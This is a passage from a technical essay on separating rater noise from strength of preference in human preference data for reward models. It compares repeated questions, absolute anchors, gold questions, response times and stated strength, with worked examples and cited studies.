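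The advantage of repetition over an expert check depends on δ. Suppose a careful rater and an expert each have a 70% chance of picking the more popular of two responses. They will agree 58% of the time, and if the rater guesses on one pair in five, agreement falls only to 56%. If people have firm opinions and change them 5% of the time, repetition works much better, because the careful rater will repeat 95% of their answers and the one who sometimes guesses will repeat 86%. But if the 70% reflects each person's own uncertainty, the careful rater will repeat only 58% of their answers, and repetition is no better than an expert check.

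Raters may also remember a pair and copy their earlier answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Spacing the repeats far apart and swapping the position of the two responses reduces this risk.

### Absolute anchors

Fang and colleagues' solution is to add judgements about single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its utility is above a low threshold, τ₁, and above a high threshold, τ₂. In practice, the questions could be "Is this answer acceptable?" and "Is it excellent?" The chance of a "yes" at each threshold is:

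q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s)

Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at which the cumulative normal distribution equals q₁ and q₂. There are now two equations for two unknowns, and the solution is:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If the shares for another response are 69% and 50%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so r is still 1 but s is 2. Judgements of the second response vary more, so moving the threshold changes fewer of them.

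The distance between the thresholds is the unit of utility, as the distance between ordered answer categories is in a survey. If someone feels everything twice as strongly but also sets the bar for "excellent" twice as far above the bar for "acceptable", their answers will not change. Anchors therefore allow comparisons between people only if the thresholds correspond to the same utilities for everyone. The method also assumes that a response's utility varies as much in a single judgement as in a comparison. With exactly two anchors, a normal distribution can fit any combination of label shares for a response, so a third anchor would help check whether that distribution is right.

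In a simulation, the method recovered both the means and the variances. Fang and colleagues then trained reward models on four real datasets in which annotators had disagreed. These are results for two of them, with anchor labels from a language model that acted as a judge:

| Training data | Method | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
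| MultiPref | Two anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The two-anchor models made large gains on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but these gains aren't good evidence that the method separated noise from strength of preference. The anchor labels came from AI judges or an existing reward model, which gave the two-anchor models information about quality that the Bradley–Terry models didn't receive. A fairer comparison would train a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels.

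The interpretation of s is also weaker because human annotators supplied the comparisons but a machine supplied the anchors, and the machine's scores may not vary as human judgements do. Testing the method as a measure of human noise would require people to answer the threshold questions.

### Gold questions

A gold question is one with a known answer that a company mixes in with ordinary work to check its raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe two ways a rater can fall short. The rater can guess on a fixed share of the items and treat the rest carefully, or have a low λ on every item.

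These raters can look alike on hard questions but differ on easy ones. Suppose one rater guesses on 20% of the items and has λ = 2 on the rest, while another never guesses but has λ = 1.4:

| True gap | Rater who guesses on 20% of items | Rater with λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% correct | 67% correct |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 89% | 94% |
| 4 | 90% | 99.6% |

The rater who guesses can never exceed 90% accuracy, because half of the guesses are wrong however obvious the answer is. The other rater's accuracy approaches 100% as the gap grows. On 100 gold questions with a gap of 4, the first rater would make about ten mistakes and the second would probably make none.

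If a developer correcting the data treats a rater's guessing as a low λ, the model will give too much weight to that rater's mistakes on obvious pairs.

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend gold questions that have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. If the answer were disputed, a response marked wrong could be a sincere opinion. But very easy questions measure guessing and reveal little about λ. With a gap of 4, a rater with λ = 2 would be right 99.97% of the time, and distinguishing that rate from 99.6% would take about a thousand questions. Under the logit formula, questions reveal the most about λ when the rater gets them right about 92% of the time, so a useful set would include some moderately hard ones.

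On moderately hard questions, the developer knows which answer is right but usually not how large the gap is, so a rater's accuracy again gives only the product λΔu. If several raters answer the same questions and the gaps are the same for all of them, the developer can estimate the raters' relative scales. Equal gaps are more plausible for questions of fact than for questions of taste. In Xing's task with rotated bars, the experimenters knew the size of every gap because they had set it. But someone who judges angles well may still be inconsistent when comparing essays.

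Liu, Cai and colleagues choose gold questions by taking the pairs an existing reward model is most confident about, and suggest that experts then review them. On most of six datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They tested gold questions on 90 annotators from the recruitment site Prolific and compared them with explicit instructions, such as "Please select the first option". Gold questions gave a larger gap in accuracy on the remaining work between annotators who got every check right and those who missed at least one.

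This shows that scores on the gold questions predict accuracy on the remaining work, but they may not measure carefulness. The remaining work also consisted of preference questions, so "accuracy" partly means agreement with other people's preferences. A careful annotator with unusual tastes could do badly on both sets of questions. Choosing the gold questions with a reward model increases this risk, because the model has learned what most raters prefer.

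Paying raters a bonus for passing a check on gold questions also changes how they behave. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that a rater who knows the pass mark has an incentive to work just hard enough to reach it. A consistency estimate from gold questions therefore applies to the payment scheme under which the rater answered.

### Why fast choices suggest large gaps

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better than when the options are close. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gradually accumulates evidence for one option or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap, Δu, but also fluctuates at random. The person decides when the total reaches a barrier at a distance *a* from the starting point, and *a* is larger for more cautious people.

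Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas for the choice and the average decision time:

P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2aΔu))

Average time = (a/Δu) × tanh(aΔu)

The first formula is the logit model with λ = 2a, so consistency here comes from caution. As Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, point out, an analyst who ignores the times is left with an ordinary logit model. The times add a second equation, which breaks the tie between these two raters:

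| Rater | Gap Δu | Barrier a | Picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, with a strong preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Cautious, with a weak preference | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 seconds |

Scoring each choice of the better option as 1 and each choice of the other as −1, then dividing the average score by the average time, gives Δu/a. The log-odds of choosing the better option are 2aΔu. Multiplying these two quantities gives 2(Δu)², so the gap Δu is the square root of half their product. For the cautious rater, the score divided by time is 0.25 and the log-odds are 2, so the gap is √(0.25 × 2/2) = 0.5.

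The solution works only because the formulas fix the random fluctuation in the evidence at 1 for everyone. Suppose a third rater has a gap of 2 and a barrier of 2, but their evidence fluctuates twice as much. This rater picks the better option 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average, exactly like the first rater. Response times can therefore separate the gap from caution, but they can separate it from noise in a person's thinking only if we assume that this noise is the same for everyone.

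Response times help most when choices are nearly unanimous. If a shopper skips almost every product on a website, the choices don't show which products they dislike most, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on choices and times simulated from models fitted to the participants in three real experiments. Using the times made it easier to find each participant's favourite option. However, the simulations assumed that people decide as the model describes.

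### Response times with weaker assumptions

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) assume much less than a full model of thinking would, only that larger differences in utility, including the noise at that moment, lead to faster choices. They call the relationship between utility difference and choice speed the chronometric function and do not specify its exact shape.

Without any assumption about noise, choices alone don't even reveal which option a person prefers on average. For example, a person whose attitude to risk varies from moment to moment might choose between 1 unit of money for certain and a 5% chance of 20 units. They could take the certain amount 60% of the time even though the gamble has a slightly higher average utility, because they occasionally like the gamble a great deal.

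Response times can expose such cases, because strong preferences should produce fast choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the choices made within it include at least as many for x as for y. In the example, the rare choices of the gamble would include the very fastest ones, so the certain option would not lead from the start and the analyst would know not to trust its 60% majority.

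If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two gaps is larger. Suppose a person picks Z over X 80% of the time, and the true gap is Δu. The noise is symmetric around Δu, so the difference at a given moment exceeds 2Δu as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. Those moments produce the fastest quarter of the person's choices of Z. The time taken for the slowest choice in that quarter is therefore the time the person takes when the difference is 2Δu.

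Now suppose the person also picks Z over Y 80% of the time. If the fastest quarter of choices for Z takes up to 2 seconds against X and up to 3 seconds against Y, the gap between Z and X is larger. Since the vote shares are the same, the choice between Z and X must also have been noisier. Response times can therefore separate noise from strength of preference, which choices alone can't do, but they show only which gap is larger, not by how much. This method also requires many answers to the same question, from one person or from a group.

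### Comparing how strongly groups feel

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, extend the method to surveys in which each person answers a question once. For each group, they calculate the lead of option x over option y at time t:

H(t) = share of the group that has chosen x by time t − share that has chosen y by time t

If x's lead over the alternative is at least as large in group A as in group B at every moment, group A has the stronger average preference for x. Suppose 60% of each group eventually chooses x. After five seconds, x leads by 10 points in group A and 5 in group B, and its lead in group A is never smaller than in group B. The final shares are the same, but the response times indicate that group A prefers x more strongly on average.

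This conclusion assumes that both groups have the same chronometric function and that a unit of utility means the same in both. If people in group B simply read more slowly, their lead will grow more slowly and their preference will look weaker. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani compared younger and older people without correcting for general speed, to keep their demonstration simple, but they advise other researchers to correct for it.

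They first checked the method on questions with a clear answer or direction of preference, such as which of two lines is longer, and it worked well. They then applied it to a representative survey in the UK on subjects such as inequality and gender discrimination. For almost 40% of the questions, the result conflicted with a significant difference in the vote shares. They suspect that several of these differences came from people giving socially acceptable answers. Nobody knows the true preferences in these cases, so the conflict is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the shares were misleading.

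### How well response times work in practice

Many platforms already record response times, so collecting them can take almost no extra effort. Whether they are informative depends on the task. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) asked people about their happiness, followed by a question about how strongly they felt. People who gave an extreme follow-up answer, such as "very happy", had answered the first question faster on average. The same pattern held across answers from the same person. But the follow-up answer explained only about half a percent of the variation in response times, so a single response time is a very weak measure of one person's strength of feeling.

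Response times can fail to indicate strength of preference in data about AI responses. Kaufmann and colleagues developed a method that ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. Ranking within each annotator removes differences in general speed. In simulations, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. But response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this was because the workers also had to rate several qualities and explain their choices, which made the times hard to interpret.

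Reading time is another likely problem. Two long answers take longer to compare than two short ones, however strong the preference. Crowdworkers may also switch to another task mid-question. An analyst can adjust for length and remove very long times, but a very short time may mean that the rater had a strong preference or didn't read the answers.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to estimate rewards more precisely, but it assumes one reward function for everyone, so it can't show which raters care more.

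People may also change how fast they respond if they know that someone is using their response times. In bargaining experiments by Krajbich and co-authors, buyers took longer to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up more. A seller could use a buyer's response time to work out how much the buyer valued the goods, which gives buyers a reason to disguise their speed. Annotators would have a similar reason if a company gave fast answers more weight or paid more for slow ones.

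### Asking people directly

The most obvious measurement is to ask the raters. Many annotation forms ask questions such as "Is this answer slightly better or clearly better?", and others ask how certain the rater is.

Asking raters how certain they are is different from asking how strongly they prefer an answer. An expert can be certain that one answer is very slightly better than another. If people report their certainty accurately, it reflects how likely they are to make the same choice again, and therefore λΔu, so it gives the same information as repeating the question. A question about strength is meant to measure Δu itself, so it could in principle separate Δu from λ.

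People may use the same words differently. One rater may call a preference "clear" when the gap is 0.5 and another only when it is 2. The second rater will then appear to have weaker preferences, even if both feel equally strongly. Liu and Netzer point out that answers on such scales have the same kind of identification problem as choices, because conclusions about the underlying feeling depend on assumptions about how it varies.

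The evidence on whether people use such scales alike is mostly indirect. Raj found that people differ in how they use a scale from 0 to 100, but this was for ratings of single answers. Still, "slightly" and "clearly" probably don't mean the same to everyone.

Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking "clear" preferences above "slight" ones only within each annotator's own answers. On MultiPref, this improved benchmark accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Using agreement between the four annotators of each pair instead of stated strength improved accuracy by 3.0 points. Stated strength may have done worse because people report it imprecisely and because having only two labels meant the method could rank few comparisons against each other.

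Agreement gave the better result when the model predicted preferences in general, but this doesn't show that agreement measures how strongly each annotator feels. Four annotators may agree because the gap is large, because they are all careful, or because they share a weak preference.

Having every rater judge the same few reference pairs can make stated strength more comparable. If one rater calls an option in a reference pair "slightly better" and another calls the same option "clearly better", the analyst can adjust their other answers for this difference in wording. This assumes that both raters prefer the option equally strongly. Overlap between raters already requires the same assumption, which is safest for pairs that differ in something nearly everyone values equally.

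### Choosing a measurement

The measurements differ in cost and in what they leave unresolved:

| Measurement | Extra cost | Main assumption | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | One more answer per repeat | Raters don't remember their first answer | The gap and λ |
| Two absolute anchors | Two yes-or-no labels per response, from several people | Thresholds mean the same to everyone, and judgements vary as much as in comparisons | Strong feelings and a personal standard |
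| Very easy gold questions | Tens of checked questions | Everyone accepts the answer, and raters can't spot the questions | Different values of λ, which all give nearly perfect accuracy |
| Gold questions with known gaps | A special task | Consistency on that task carries over to ordinary work | Skill at the task and consistency in general |
| Response times | Little if the software records them, but many answers | The same link between gap and speed for everyone | The gap and noise in thinking, as well as reading speed |
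| Stated strength | One more click | "Slightly" and "clearly" mean the same to everyone | Strong feelings and a readiness to use strong words |
| Stated certainty | One more click | People know how sure they are and report it alike | The gap and λ |
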